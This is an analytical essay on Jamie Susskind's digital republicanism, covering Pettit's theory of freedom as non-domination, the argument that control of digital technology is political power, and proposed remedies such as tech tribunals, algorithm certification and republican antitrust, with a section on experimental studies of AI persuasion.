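# Jamie Susskind's digital republicanism: control of digital technology as political power

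## Susskind's two books and the republican idea of freedom

Jamie Susskind is an English barrister who writes about technology and politics. He argues that whoever controls powerful digital technology holds political power over the people who have to live with it, and that democracies should make that power accountable, much as they already impose duties on doctors, lawyers and bankers. In this argument, "computational power" means control over code, data and platforms, not the quantity of computer chips that the phrase usually refers to in discussions of AI.

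Susskind's argument matters for governing AI because it shifts attention from the system to the people who control it. When a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a mortgage, a regulator can ask whether the algorithm is accurate and whether it discriminates. Susskind thinks both questions are important, but the bank could pass both tests and still be able to change the algorithm next month without giving reasons or letting rejected applicants appeal. He is concerned with this remaining power, and he judges it by the standard of republicanism with a small r, the political theory that law and government exist chiefly to prevent unaccountable power. This use of the term does not refer to the US Republican Party or to abolishing the monarchy. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, ranks Susskind's second book, *The Digital Republic*, among the most thorough discussions of AI and republican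 freedom.

### What each book sets out to do

Susskind is a practising barrister whose chambers, 11KBW, list data protection and online safety among his fields. He has represented the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, in its case against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and he advised Ofcom, the communications regulator, on its investigation of an online suicide forum.

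*Future Politics* is the more philosophical of the two books. Susskind (2018) gives four chapters to the technology, works through power, liberty, democracy and justice, and reaches his remedies only in the nineteenth chapter of twenty. Throughout, he asks how far powerful digital systems should govern people's lives, and on what terms. Asked for the ideal outcome in the Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018), he was "reluctant to give you a definitive blueprint" and said he had tried to sketch the arguments that various sides might use, not one vision. Varghese (2026), in a review of *Future Politics*, complains that its two remedies, transparency and a new separation of powers, lack detail, which is roughly what one would expect given that Susskind had declined to write a programme.

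*The Digital Republic* (2022) sets out Susskind's programme. In Digital Trends' *The world needs a better way to regulate Big Tech's unchecked power*, he described it as a "reasonably comprehensive legal regime", with professional duties for powerful people in the industry, a broader antitrust law and ways to contest companies' algorithmic decisions. He wants to replace what he calls market individualism, an outlook that leaves technology mainly to competition, contract and individual consent. In a 2022 interview, Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, he objected to the habit of responding with a new law each time something goes wrong in the tech industry. He thought the problems were too big for that and wanted a system of ideas first.

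Both books are about technology that humans control. In the Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), Susskind said that his book was not really about "AI overlords taking over the world". He accepted that this might eventually happen, but said there is an important period before it in which specific humans still control the machines. *The Digital Republic* likewise targets the people and firms that own, design and control digital technologies. Susskind's remedies work by putting pressure on an owner or operator, so they would not apply to an AI system that had escaped everyone's control.

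Susskind also told Bristol Ideas that his arguments "really only apply" to countries that are democratic and have the rule of law, and he set China and Russia aside. This restriction is consistent with his theory. Making a company answerable takes courts, regulators and legislatures, and if nobody can hold those bodies to account, regulation merely hands the company's power to the state. Republicans have worried about both dangers since Rome. In *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy*, an essay he wrote the month after Elon Musk bid for Twitter, Susskind uses the Roman names *imperium* for unaccountable state power and *dominium* for unaccountable private power.

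### Freedom as having no master

Modern arguments about political freedom tend to start from *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave in Oxford (Berlin, 1958). Berlin distinguished negative liberty from positive liberty. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Positive liberty is being one's own master, so that one's life and decisions depend on oneself and not on outside forces.

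Berlin observed that negative liberty depends on how far control reaches, not on who exercises it. A "liberal-minded despot" who mostly left his subjects alone could therefore give them a great deal of it, perhaps more than some democracies would. Berlin reported this as a feature of the concept, but republicans think it shows that the concept leaves something out.

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone to say what. According to Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, one person dominates another to the extent that he or she

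1. has the capacity to interfere,
2. can do it with impunity and at will,
3. and can do it in certain choices that are open to the other person.

Pettit defines interference as a more or less deliberate attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice, so getting in someone's way by accident does not count. Force, threats and manipulation all do. Manipulation includes rigging the agenda and shaping people's beliefs by deceit, which is one reason the definition applies so easily to search engines and news feeds. The capacity to interfere must be ready for use, so a group that would first have to organise itself does not yet dominate anyone. "With impunity" means that the interferer pays no penalty and owes nobody a justification, and "at will" means that he can start whenever he likes. Because the definition refers to certain choices, domination can be limited to part of someone's life, as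 when an employer dominates a worker on the job but not elsewhere.

Pettit adds that only an agent can dominate others, either a person or a collective body such as a company. This excludes systems and networks, a strong restriction for a theory that people now apply to the internet.

The definition does not require the interference to happen. The standard illustration is a slave with a kind master, who could whip him or order him about but never does. By the negative definition, this slave has a good deal of freedom. Republicans deny that he is free, because he does as he likes only while the master lets him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* extends the case to a slave who studies his master's temper over the years and gets better at staying on his good side. The master interferes less and less, so the slave's negative liberty grows. His life has surely improved,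 but it would be strange to say that he is becoming free.

The same structure appears in ordinary jobs. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) imagines an employer who has the power to fire people for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they want at election time. They speak only with the employer's permission, and Pettit calls this latitude rather than liberty.

Susskind's essay describes an indulgence of this kind that Facebook once gave its users. The company had promised them a say in its rules, including a vote on new policies that drew enough comments. In late 2012 at least 667,000 users voted on one set of changes, and 88% of them voted against. Facebook did not withdraw the changes, saying that the result would bind it only if 30% of all users took part, which would have meant more than 300 million votes. The users' say depended on the company's willingness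 to grant it, and Facebook eventually stopped holding votes.

One person can interfere with another without dominating them. In an example of Pettit's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she pleads for them tonight, Bob will refuse, and so interfere with her. But he is not her master, because he is acting on her instructions and has to answer to her for how he carries them out. Pettit thinks that a state can have roughly the same relationship to its citizens. A speed limit interferes with every driver, but it does not dominate them if they have an equal share in controlling the state that enforces it.

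The republican idea of freedom allows Susskind to call for a good deal of new law without conceding that each new law takes away some of people's freedom, so long as the lawmakers are accountable to the people.

Republicans disagree about what it takes to control a power. The procedural camp holds that reliable and effective rules are enough if everybody concerned knows about them, while the democratic camp holds that the people concerned must have control themselves, directly or through representatives. A social network that published its rules and could not depart from them would largely satisfy the procedural camp, even if its users had no say. Susskind leans towards the democratic view. He told Bristol Ideas that platforms should reflect the moral and civic values of the people they affect.

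Some philosophers think non-domination is just secure non-interference, and that what is wrong with the kind master is the chance that he will turn nasty. Pettit replies that a master of exceptionally good character is very unlikely to interfere but is still a master. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, disputes Pettit's claim that the republican conception of freedom can explain how laws make people freer and the negative conception cannot. He argues that the negative conception can explain this too, because a law may interfere with one action while protecting people against greater interference overall. He seems right about that, at least for something like a law against assault. His argument does less to answer the case of the indulgent employer, where nobody has interfered but the complaint remains.

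The dispute affects how to treat a powerful company with a long record of good behaviour. That record is a reason to leave the company alone if the problem is the risk that it will behave badly, but it is irrelevant if the problem is that people live at its mercy. Susskind holds the second view. He told Digital Trends that a republican would argue "against the idea of kings, not just against a particular ...", and would ask for employment rights instead of hoping for better bosses.

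Republican freedom does not require a world without power. Under what Pettit calls the eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, given what those others could do to them. He applies the test to the basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter for flourishing in a particular society. These vary with technology and culture, so people today need a different list from the one Roman citizens needed. Online speech could easily be added to the modern list, but the test cannot measure how much protection against a platform a person needs before she can look its owner in the eye.

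### Five principles of digital freedom

In *Future Politics* Susskind reaches the republican position by way of four rivals. Varghese summarises the five as follows.

- Digital libertarianism: freedom means freedom from technology, and "begins where technology ends".
- Digital liberalism: technology should have a design that provides freedom for the individual.
- Digital confederalism: people are freest when they can opt for whichever technology they think best for them.
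- Digital paternalism: technology should protect people from the harmful consequences of their own actions.
- Digital republicanism: nobody should be subject to the arbitrary power of those who control digital technology.

In Susskind's later essay, a digital libertarian is someone who wants to leave the whole digital realm to the market, rather than someone who wants to switch it off, as in 2018. The essay also adds digital nationalists and digital socialists.

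Varghese explains Susskind's choice of republicanism using Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty. On this account, negative liberty misses how software can quietly narrow people's choices without anyone directly forcing them. Positive liberty, understood as self-mastery, also falls short because digital prompts shape the self that is supposed to be in control. Susskind therefore judges freedom by how far people can influence and govern the technologies that influence and govern them.

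The complaint about negative liberty is weaker than it looks, because a defender of negative liberty can count covert manipulation as interference. Pettit does so himself, and says that Berlin broadly supports his view of interference. The republican case is stronger when a company has not yet manipulated anyone but could start at any time.

It is also stronger when one tests the other principles against the example of the kind master. Under paternalism, the software's designer is in the kind master's position, unless the user has set the terms herself, as Andrea did. Liberal design may give people a great deal of choice, but the designer can take it away in the next update. Avoiding technology helps little because, as Susskind points out, algorithms of hidden design increasingly determine access to credit, housing and jobs, and a lender can score an applicant who doesn't own a phone. None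 of this settles what the rules of a platform should be. Citizens who controlled those rules might well vote for liberal ones, or for paternalist ones in the case of children.

Confederalism is harder to dismiss. People who can easily leave a service depend on it less, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reducing dependency as one of two ways to make a master less of a master, the other being to curb his arbitrary power. So a republican ought to welcome easy exit. But switching services lets people choose whose rules they live under without giving them a say in those rules, and the choice is of little use to someone whose friends or customers all use the same service. How far exit can stand in for accountability depends on how easily people can leave, which will differ between a search engine, a social network and a mortgage lender.

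## The case that control of digital technology is political power

Republican theory explains what is wrong with having a master. Susskind needs a further argument to show that the people who control digital technology are masters, and he makes it in five steps.

1. Digital systems are becoming more capable, more integrated into daily life and better able to record it.
2. These systems can fix what people do, watch them, and filter what they see of the world.
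3. Whoever controls the systems therefore gains power over the people who live with them.
4. This power gathers in large technology firms and in the state.
5. Where the holders of this power do not have to answer for it, they dominate the people subject to it.

Susskind's argument starts from a forecast. He told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that three trends were carrying people into what he calls the "digital lifeworld". First, machines were learning to do things that used to need human talent, such as reading lips or playing Go, and this part of the forecast now looks cautious. Second, computers, which once filled rooms, would soon disappear into furniture, clothes and even bodies. Third, more and more of what people say, buy and feel was turning into lasting data.

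Susskind calls the three powers in the second step force, scrutiny and perception-control. He explains force with an image borrowed from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in which you can walk past a "Do Not Enter" sign and take the consequences, but a locked door keeps you out. Video shops used to fine people who returned a film late, whereas a film rented on Amazon Prime disappears from the device. In Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023), he adds a more political example. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post article about Hunter Biden, stopping users from sending tweets with the link instead of penalising them afterwards.

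Scrutiny works in two ways. People who know they are being watched tend to discipline themselves, and whoever holds the data can use it to influence them, as Cambridge Analytica tried to do by tailoring political messages to individual voters. Perception-control is the power of search engines and news feeds to decide what people notice. Susskind compares it to running a meeting, where the surest way to prevent a change is to keep it off the agenda. Clara Hendrickson, who reviewed *Future Politics* for Boston Review, gives the example of Google employees who, after Donald Trump's travel ban, considered altering search functions to lead users to donation pages for pro-immigration organisations. A republican can object to their having that option without knowing whether they used it, and without disliking the cause.

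Whether these powers amount to political power depends on scale. Susskind imagines a vending machine that raises the price of a Diet Coke on hot days. Its owner controls other people through code, but dealing with him doesn't require a political theory. Code becomes politically important when it governs something people badly need and cannot easily get elsewhere. In Truthout's *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics*, Susskind says he expects this to happen often because technology firms often establish monopolies through network effects. Each new user makes a service more useful to the others, so the biggest service tends to keep growing. This explanation fits social networks well but fits a mortgage lender's scoring system much less well, so the case for treating the lender's power as political has to rest on how much the decision affects the applicant.

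The final step explains a remark Susskind made to Bristol Ideas about Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. People were asking whether Musk understood free speech and would run the platform well. Susskind answered that the problem was not Musk but "the idea of Elon Musk", much as he objects to all kings, not just bad ones. Nobody can know how an owner will behave in ten years, or who will replace him. The remark does not settle how unaccountable a particular owner is. Musk, like anyone in his position, had to deal with courts, advertisers and European regulators, so unaccountability is a matter of degree, and it changes with the law.

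### A car that will not speed

In interviews, Susskind often uses the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who has to reach a hospital in an emergency. If she were driving, she could break the speed limit and accept the penalty later, but the car may prevent her from going even one mile an hour over.

The emergency shows only that code is rigid. Whether anyone dominates the passenger depends on who sets the limit. Suppose two cars both stop accelerating at 70 miles an hour. In one, the software applies a limit that a legislature enacted and that citizens can contest. In the other, the manufacturer chose the limit and can change it overnight with an update. The two cases differ under Pettit's three conditions of domination.

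| Condition | Limit set by contestable public law | Limit the maker can change at will |
|---|---|---|
| A capacity to interfere | Met: the state can slow every car | Met: the maker can slow every car it has sold |
| With impunity and at will | Not met, if lawmakers act in public, courts can review the rule and voters can remove its authors | Met, unless a law, a regulator or the fear of losing customers restrains the maker |
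| In certain choices open to the person | Met: how fast to travel | Met: how fast to travel |

The two passengers have the same journey, but only the second has a master. The second passenger would still have a master even if the manufacturer had programmed an exception for emergencies and the legislature had forgotten to. The first passenger would then live under a worse rule, perhaps a fatally bad one, but she could campaign or go to court to change it. The NSW Bar Association's *The Digital Republic*, a review of Susskind's book, quotes him as locating freedom in "the ability to challenge the decisions of even the mightiest powers".

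The public-law column depends heavily on the word "contestable". A government that nobody could challenge would meet all three conditions, and with software in every car it could enforce its rules far more completely than any traffic police. The manufacturer still has a role too, because its staff must translate the statute into code and decide what the car does where the statute is vague. They normally do this work in private.

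Code can also set different rules for different people, which speed limits now cannot do. Susskind points out that a car could let a cautious driver go faster than an accident-prone one, and he declines to call this good or bad. Such rules might well be fairer, but a company could also adjust them to raise its profits. Drivers with different limits would find it harder to notice an unfair one or to complain about it together.

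### Market individualism and the consent trap

On the market view, competition would restrain the maker of the second car. Buyers who disliked its speed limits would go elsewhere, so the company would not be acting with impunity. This reply is typical of market individualism, which Susskind describes in his 2022 essay as treating the market as both a source of innovation and a reliable regulator of the firms in it.

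Susskind thinks technology is already governed by law, but badly. In a chapter called "The Mild West", he argues that the industry operates under a tangle of weak rules that mostly serve its own interests, according to The Irish Times' review, *The Digital Republic* (2022). His examples include consent and Section 230, the American statute that gives platforms broad immunity over the content their users post.

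Susskind uses the term "consent trap" for the law's reliance on people to protect themselves by reading terms and conditions and deciding whether to agree. Hardly anyone reads them. Those who do tend not to understand them, and those who understand them find phrases such as "we may share your data with third parties", which could mean almost anything. Nobody can negotiate the terms, so people must accept them all or go without the service. Clicking "I agree" then gives the company legal cover for whatever it wanted to do. Susskind objects that the law here reinforces an imbalance of power that it ought to offset.

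Shorter and clearer terms would help with some of this, but they would not remove the company's power over its customers. Suppose the buyer of the second car reads a plain sentence saying that the manufacturer may change her speed limit whenever it likes, and agrees. Her choice is informed, but the manufacturer has as much power over her as before. Susskind contrasts this with medicine, where a doctor owes a patient a duty of care whatever their contract says, because the doctor knows more and can do more harm.

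Susskind has a similar objection to the proposal that companies should pay people for their data. He thinks most users already get a good bargain, since they exchange information worth little to each of them for free use of Google and Facebook. He worries instead about the effect on privacy, liberty and democracy when a company holds data about a whole society, which it would still hold after paying each person a small sum. A defender of payment might reply that users who bargained as a group could demand a say as well as money. The say, rather than the money, would go some way towards meeting Susskind's objection.

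### The case for leaving technology to the market

There are better arguments for market individualism than that users click "I agree". Anderson, in *Rousing the Weary Giants*, traces its mood to the 1996 declaration in which John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments that they had no sovereignty over the internet. That mood rests on a belief that competition serves the public good. Anderson thinks the growth of the internet bears out the saying that America innovates while Europe regulates.

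The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a more precise version, which he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make the case that serious harm will follow. This position is strong because officials cannot know in advance which uses of a technology will prove valuable, and nobody complains about the loss of a product that never existed. A regulator's bad decision also binds every company at once, whereas a rival can profit by improving on a single company's bad decision.

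A defender of markets can even make the point in republican terms, because an official who decides who may build things also has power, and a market with many sellers leaves no single seller as master. Susskind gives this side some support when he argues that the present weak rules suit big companies, which have many lawyers, and burden small ones. Stronger rules might do the same.

Susskind replies that regulation can itself produce innovation. Legal standards push firms to compete to meet and exceed them, so firms might one day race to build the most transparent algorithm. Standards also create trust. Susskind would rather eat in a restaurant that has a hygiene certificate, and ride in a self-driving car that is heavily regulated. He says that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is burdensome but made business between countries easier by giving them one set of rules. He grants that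 bad regulation does stifle innovation, but thinks that slowing innovation may occasionally be right.

Susskind's examples show that regulation and innovation don't always conflict. They don't answer Thierer's worry about products that never appear, since they are all of regulated things that exist. Susskind's argument from network effects is stronger. These effects make a service hard to leave, so competition restrains its owner less. Car buyers are stuck in much the same way when the maker changes the rules after the sale.

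### Whether the trouble lies in business models

Hendrickson agrees that the influence of a few technology companies is a problem for democracy. But she argues that many of the harms people blame on technology come from ordinary commercial decisions. Gig-economy companies underpay their workers because of how they have chosen to do business, not because the software requires it. YouTube's autoplay function led viewers to extremist videos because the company sold their attention to advertisers, and a video site could use algorithms to filter its content without doing that. She also thinks technology firms enjoy being cast as political actors. Mark Zuckerberg called Facebook "more like a government than a traditional company", and Airbnb's head of policy spoke of "democratizing capitalism". Hendrickson thinks this civic image has done much to shield the companies from scrutiny.

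The objection about business models is compatible with most of the five steps. Susskind claims that control of technology gives people power, and the business model helps explain what they use that power for. YouTube could act on its aim of holding viewers' attention because it controlled what played next. Susskind also says in *Future Politics* that many of the problems he describes are "problems with us" rather than with technology, so he is closer to his critics than the objection suggests.

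Hendrickson's criticism is strongest on remedies. If a company mistreats its drivers because it classes them as independent contractors, employment law can deal with that directly, and an inspection of the company's algorithm might find nothing wrong. Calling every such case digital power risks leading regulators to examine the code when the problem is in the contract.

The worry that comparing technology companies to governments flatters them is fair as a warning about rhetoric. Facebook created an Oversight Board, a partly independent body that can overturn its decisions on content, and the board looks much like a constitutional court. Susskind calls the board a positive step in one way, but objects that it exists only because the company's leaders wanted it. When he calls a company's power political, he is therefore also asking who elected the company to hold it, a question the companies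 leave out when they use the word themselves.

### What experiments show about perception-control

Perception-control is the hardest of the three powers to verify. A car programmed not to speed plainly constrains its passenger, but a feed or chatbot that selects what people read may or may not change what they think. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, though neither was designed to test Susskind's theory.

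Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a non-political chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth, AI raised nearly 15 pence more for Save the Children out of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did.

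AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In a follow-up five to ten months later, which the researchers had not preregistered, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

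Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to hidden influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

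These results are awkward for Susskind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Only manipulation counts as interference on Pettit's definition. The large effects came mainly from persuasion, the kind of influence republicans have least reason to fear, while covert influence had very little effect. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot wins an open argument with false claims that its listener cannot detect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence so far that AI persuasion is working outside experiments.

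This objection matters even if domination requires no actual interference, as republicans hold, because domination still requires the capacity to interfere. A company whose hidden efforts barely change anyone's mind has little of that capacity, at least over settled political opinions.

But Susskind's claim is broader than this. The stealth chatbot could argue its position only when the subject came up, while whoever controls a feed or search engine can choose the subject, and he puts most weight on that power over the agenda. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that companies that build persuasive models could decide which positions the models argue for, and so gain influence even if everybody had equal access to the models. That would be perception-control by the supplier, which neither study measured.

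The closest evidence comes from two shopping experiments with 2,012 people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had participants choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the titles were sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, they chose sponsored books nearly three times as often. People probably care less about which free book they get than about economic policy, so they may be easier to steer on the book. But the chatbot here was helping to decide what they saw, which is much closer to the power Susskind describes.

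## What The Digital Republic proposes

*Future Politics* proposed transparency and a new separation of powers as remedies for digital power. Transparency would let outsiders examine the systems that govern people's lives. Constitutions keep lawmaking, government and judging in different hands, and Susskind wanted similar checks on force, scrutiny and perception-control, so that no company or state could monopolise them. The 2026 review complained of a lack of detail because Susskind had not explained how to make an algorithm transparent when it is too complex for people to understand, or which institutions could restrain companies that operate beyond any one state's jurisdiction.

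*The Digital Republic* partly fills the first gap, mainly by proposing to test what algorithms do instead of explaining each decision. For the second, it relies on national law, which some critics consider too weak to regulate multinational companies.

### Four principles

Susskind discussed the book's four principles with Bristol Ideas.

1. **Preservation:** the democratic state must survive. Hamilton quotes Susskind as calling this "the most basic goal of digital republicanism".
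2. **Domination:** the law should reduce the unaccountable power that comes with digital technology.
3. **Democracy:** powerful technologies should, as far as possible, reflect the moral and civic values of the people who live under them.
4. **Parsimony:** the state should not become too powerful in the course of doing all this.

The democracy principle means that the same platform may need different rules in different countries. Holocaust denial is a crime in France but lawful in the United States, and Susskind sees no reason why French users should live under American speech norms, or American users under French ones. Hamilton objects that a democratic community's values can be oppressive.

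Parsimony is Susskind's guard against *imperium*, unaccountable state power. Its effect is clear in his plans for social media, where Parliament could set general aims but the state could never rule on particular posts or users. Its effect on his plans for licensing is harder to see. An agency that can keep a product off the market has a great deal of power over its maker, so by Susskind's own standard it would have to give reasons for refusing a licence and allow appeals.

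### Why rights to sue are not enough

Susskind told Bristol Ideas that the law has two main ways to hold companies accountable. It can give individuals rights to sue or appeal, or it can set enforceable standards for an industry, a product or a class of people. He wants both, because individual rights work badly when the harm is collective. If several social networks together made public debate worse, a voter who sued would struggle to show what any one of them had done to her, and a court could hardly calculate damages. A regulator can enforce a standard without finding a victim. Societies already set such standards for food, buildings and cars.

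Standards need somebody to enforce them, though, and Susskind admits that technology companies often outmatch regulators in court and hire away their scientists. Private claims can help when a regulator lacks the money or courage to act. In a reader's review on Goodreads, David Wineberg (2022) reports the book's figure that private claimants filed 97% of the lawsuits to enforce American federal statutes between 2000 and 2010. Wineberg thinks this is a disgrace and that government should do its own enforcing. The figure also suggests that a regime without private claims would need a lot of public money for enforcement.

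The main instruments are as follows.

| Instrument | Who acts | On whom | With what sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech tribunal | A person affected by an important algorithmic decision | The organisation that made it | A ruling against the organisation |
| Collective enforcement | A group of people with the same complaint | A company | A class action, or small automatic fines for ignoring complaints |
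| Certification | A regulator | The maker of a high-risk product | Refusal of approval |
| Professional duties | A professional regulator | Powerful individuals in the industry | A fine or disqualification |
| Inspectorate | Public inspectors | Companies under a duty of openness | Findings that regulators and claimants can use |
| Republican antitrust | A competition authority | Merging or dominant companies | A blocked merger or a break-up |
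| "Adequate systems" duty | A regulator | Social media platforms | Legal penalties for inadequate systems |
| Deliberative mini-public | A panel of citizens | Lawmakers and regulators | None of its own, if it only advises |

Su-ming Khoo, a sociologist at the University of Galway who reviewed the book, calls its regulatory principles and solutions "quite familiar". Susskind himself says in his 2022 essay that measures of this kind are commonplace in other industries and that only the technology industry treats them as heresy.

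### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job at an insurance company. Software from an outside supplier gives her a low score, and the company rejects her before anyone reads her application. She suspects her race contributed to the rejection, but her only information about the decision is a two-line email.

Susskind would let a job applicant assessed by hiring software go to a tech tribunal, a specialist body for disputes about "high-stakes algorithms". According to the NSW Bar Association's review, such algorithms have a significant effect on people's lives, involve moral or political value judgements, and give the decision-maker relative power over the person concerned. Hiring software easily fits this description because the job matters to the applicant, somebody had to decide what a good candidate looks like, and the employer can turn her away.

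The book covers tech tribunals and deliberative mini-publics, which are panels of citizens, in separate chapters, and they do different jobs. A tribunal would settle this woman's case, while a mini-public might recommend rules for hiring software. The Irish Times seems to confuse the two when it describes the tribunals as panels of citizens and compares them to Ireland's Citizens' Assembly.

She would struggle to prove her case at the tribunal. Someone who alleges discrimination generally has to prove it, and she cannot see inside the software. The supplier may protect it as a trade secret, and even the supplier's engineers may not know why it gave her that score. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that opacity should never be a defence. Once a claimant makes a credible allegation, the company should have to show that its system complies with the law, and if it cannot, "the problem is with the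 system, not with the law". This would probably help her more than any other single change. But it isn't obvious how she could make her allegation credible with only one email. If the tribunal required very little evidence, nearly every rejected applicant could force an employer to defend itself, but if it required much more, she would lose before the burden moved to the company.

Certification could give the applicant some of the protection she lacks, and might have done so before she applied. A tester can run the software on many applications and compare how candidates from different racial groups fare, even though nobody may be able to explain an individual score. Software that passed would get a stamp of approval. Cohen, in *Bringing the Internet under control*, likes this idea and compares it to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs before they go on sale.

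The certificate might also count against her. Susskind says that an approved system would be very unlikely to have discriminated against any particular person, and the employer would no doubt tell the tribunal so. Yet software that treats racial groups equally on average can still wrongly assess someone with an unusual career. The supplier may also have updated the software since the test, in which case the certificate applies only to an earlier version.

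Susskind also wants new public bodies with the staff and powers to investigate technology companies and test whether their products comply with the law, and he would put companies under a duty of openness. Cohen compares the audits to inspections of industrial plants. If software scores applications, an inspector could discover that the latest update had changed the pattern of rejections, which an applicant could never find out alone. Inspectors could also examine what companies keep as trade secrets, but the software would still be complex, so they would depend heavily on testing. For the applicant, the most useful disclosure might be the simplest, a line in the decision email telling her that software had scored her application. Without it, she might never think of going to a tribunal.

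### When the algorithm is accurate but objectionable

Now suppose that the inspectors find no racial bias, and that the software marked the woman down because she typed her name without capital letters. Wineberg reports from the book that people who do this are far more likely to default on a loan. Discrimination law covers characteristics such as race, sex and age, but not how people type their names.

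Susskind has a two-part test for cases like this, which Hamilton quotes. An algorithm must be technically sound, and it must be consistent with the moral standards of the community in the context where it is used, "as determined in democratic processes". Under the first part, the supplier would have to show that typing habits predict how well people work. Even if they do, the software could still fail the second part, because the community may think that nobody should lose a job over capital letters.

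Susskind gave Democracy Paradox two real examples of this kind. Facebook patented a method of judging people's creditworthiness by that of their friends. People with Hotmail addresses are also apparently twice as likely to crash their cars, so an insurer might want to take email addresses into account. Some people would let the insurer use this correlation, while others would say that an email address should have no bearing on something as important as insurance. Under Susskind's test, the public would make this choice, which companies now usually make without telling anyone.

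The second part of the test will be awkward to apply. Machine learning can turn up thousands of odd correlations, and no legislature is going to debate them all. In most cases a tribunal or regulator would have to work out what the community's standards imply for capital letters or Hotmail, with no vote to guide it. Officials would then make many of the moral decisions that Susskind wants made democratically. General rules could reduce the problem, for instance by limiting hiring software to information with an obvious connection to the job. Such a rule would also exclude some accurate predictions, which people who favour basing decisions on statistics would consider a drawback.

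### Groups, professionals and monopolies

The insurer may have rejected thousands of people in the same way. Few of them would go to a tribunal alone, so Susskind also proposes collective enforcement. Wineberg mentions class actions and, more unusually, automatic fines of perhaps a dollar a minute for a company that fails to answer a complaint within the hour. The company would pay without a court hearing. The fines should end slow replies, but they would do little about a company that promptly sends everyone the same useless answer.

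Susskind would also regulate individuals. As a barrister, he has a professional regulator that can fine him or strike him off, and he thinks people who design algorithms for jobs, mortgages or insurance should have comparable duties to act with integrity and be fit and proper for the work. Such duties are flexible, because a duty of integrity also applies to technologies that were unknown when it became law. In the applicant's case, the supplier's head of product would risk a personal penalty for knowingly selling biased software.

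It is less clear which workers should have these duties. Susskind usually speaks of senior or powerful people, but Wineberg takes him to want degrees and licences for software engineers in general, and Cohen reports that he would fine or disqualify people who moderate websites. The difference matters because a junior engineer, unlike a pharmacist who can refuse to fill a dangerous prescription, may have written a small part of a system whose effects she never sees. Cohen thinks the plan for moderators has "Orwellian overtones" that would make it a political nonstarter in the United States.

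The last danger to the applicant is that every insurer in her city might buy the same software, so that one bad score would count against her at every firm. Competition law could help by keeping several suppliers in business. Susskind told Digital Trends that merger authorities should consider media diversity and the concentration of political and social power as well as price. A regulator could then stop the supplier from buying its main rival even if the merger would make the software cheaper. Breaking up a company is also one way to disperse its power, so competition law gives the separation of powers from *Future Politics* a more practical form.

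Susskind doesn't care if critics say this is no longer antitrust. A more serious problem is that cheaper software and concentrated power have no common measure. An authority weighing one against the other would have a lot of discretion, and companies would find its decisions hard to predict. Parsimony counts against giving officials such discretion without clear criteria and judicial review.

### Social media and the European dispute bodies

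Susskind proposes that social media platforms have a duty to maintain "adequate systems" for meeting goals set by law. For example, a platform might need an adequate system for removing misinformation about vaccines. It would choose its own staff and procedures, but a regulator would have the final say on whether the system was good enough. Susskind accepts that "adequate" is vague, but replies that the law is full of vague tests, which become more precise as people apply them. In the meantime, a cautious platform might remove lawful posts, so the regulator would have to look at wrongful removals too.

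His model was a bill that the British government was then considering, which became the Online Safety Act 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act also resembles his proposals but does not derive from them, since an essay that Susskind published before the book lists it among the measures the EU was already preparing. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, and fines for breaking it can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

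The Act also created something close to a tech tribunal for social media. A user can take a dispute, free or for a nominal fee, to an independent body certified by a national regulator if a platform removes her post, suspends her account, or leaves up a post she reported. The platform must engage with the body in good faith and pay the body's fees if the user wins.

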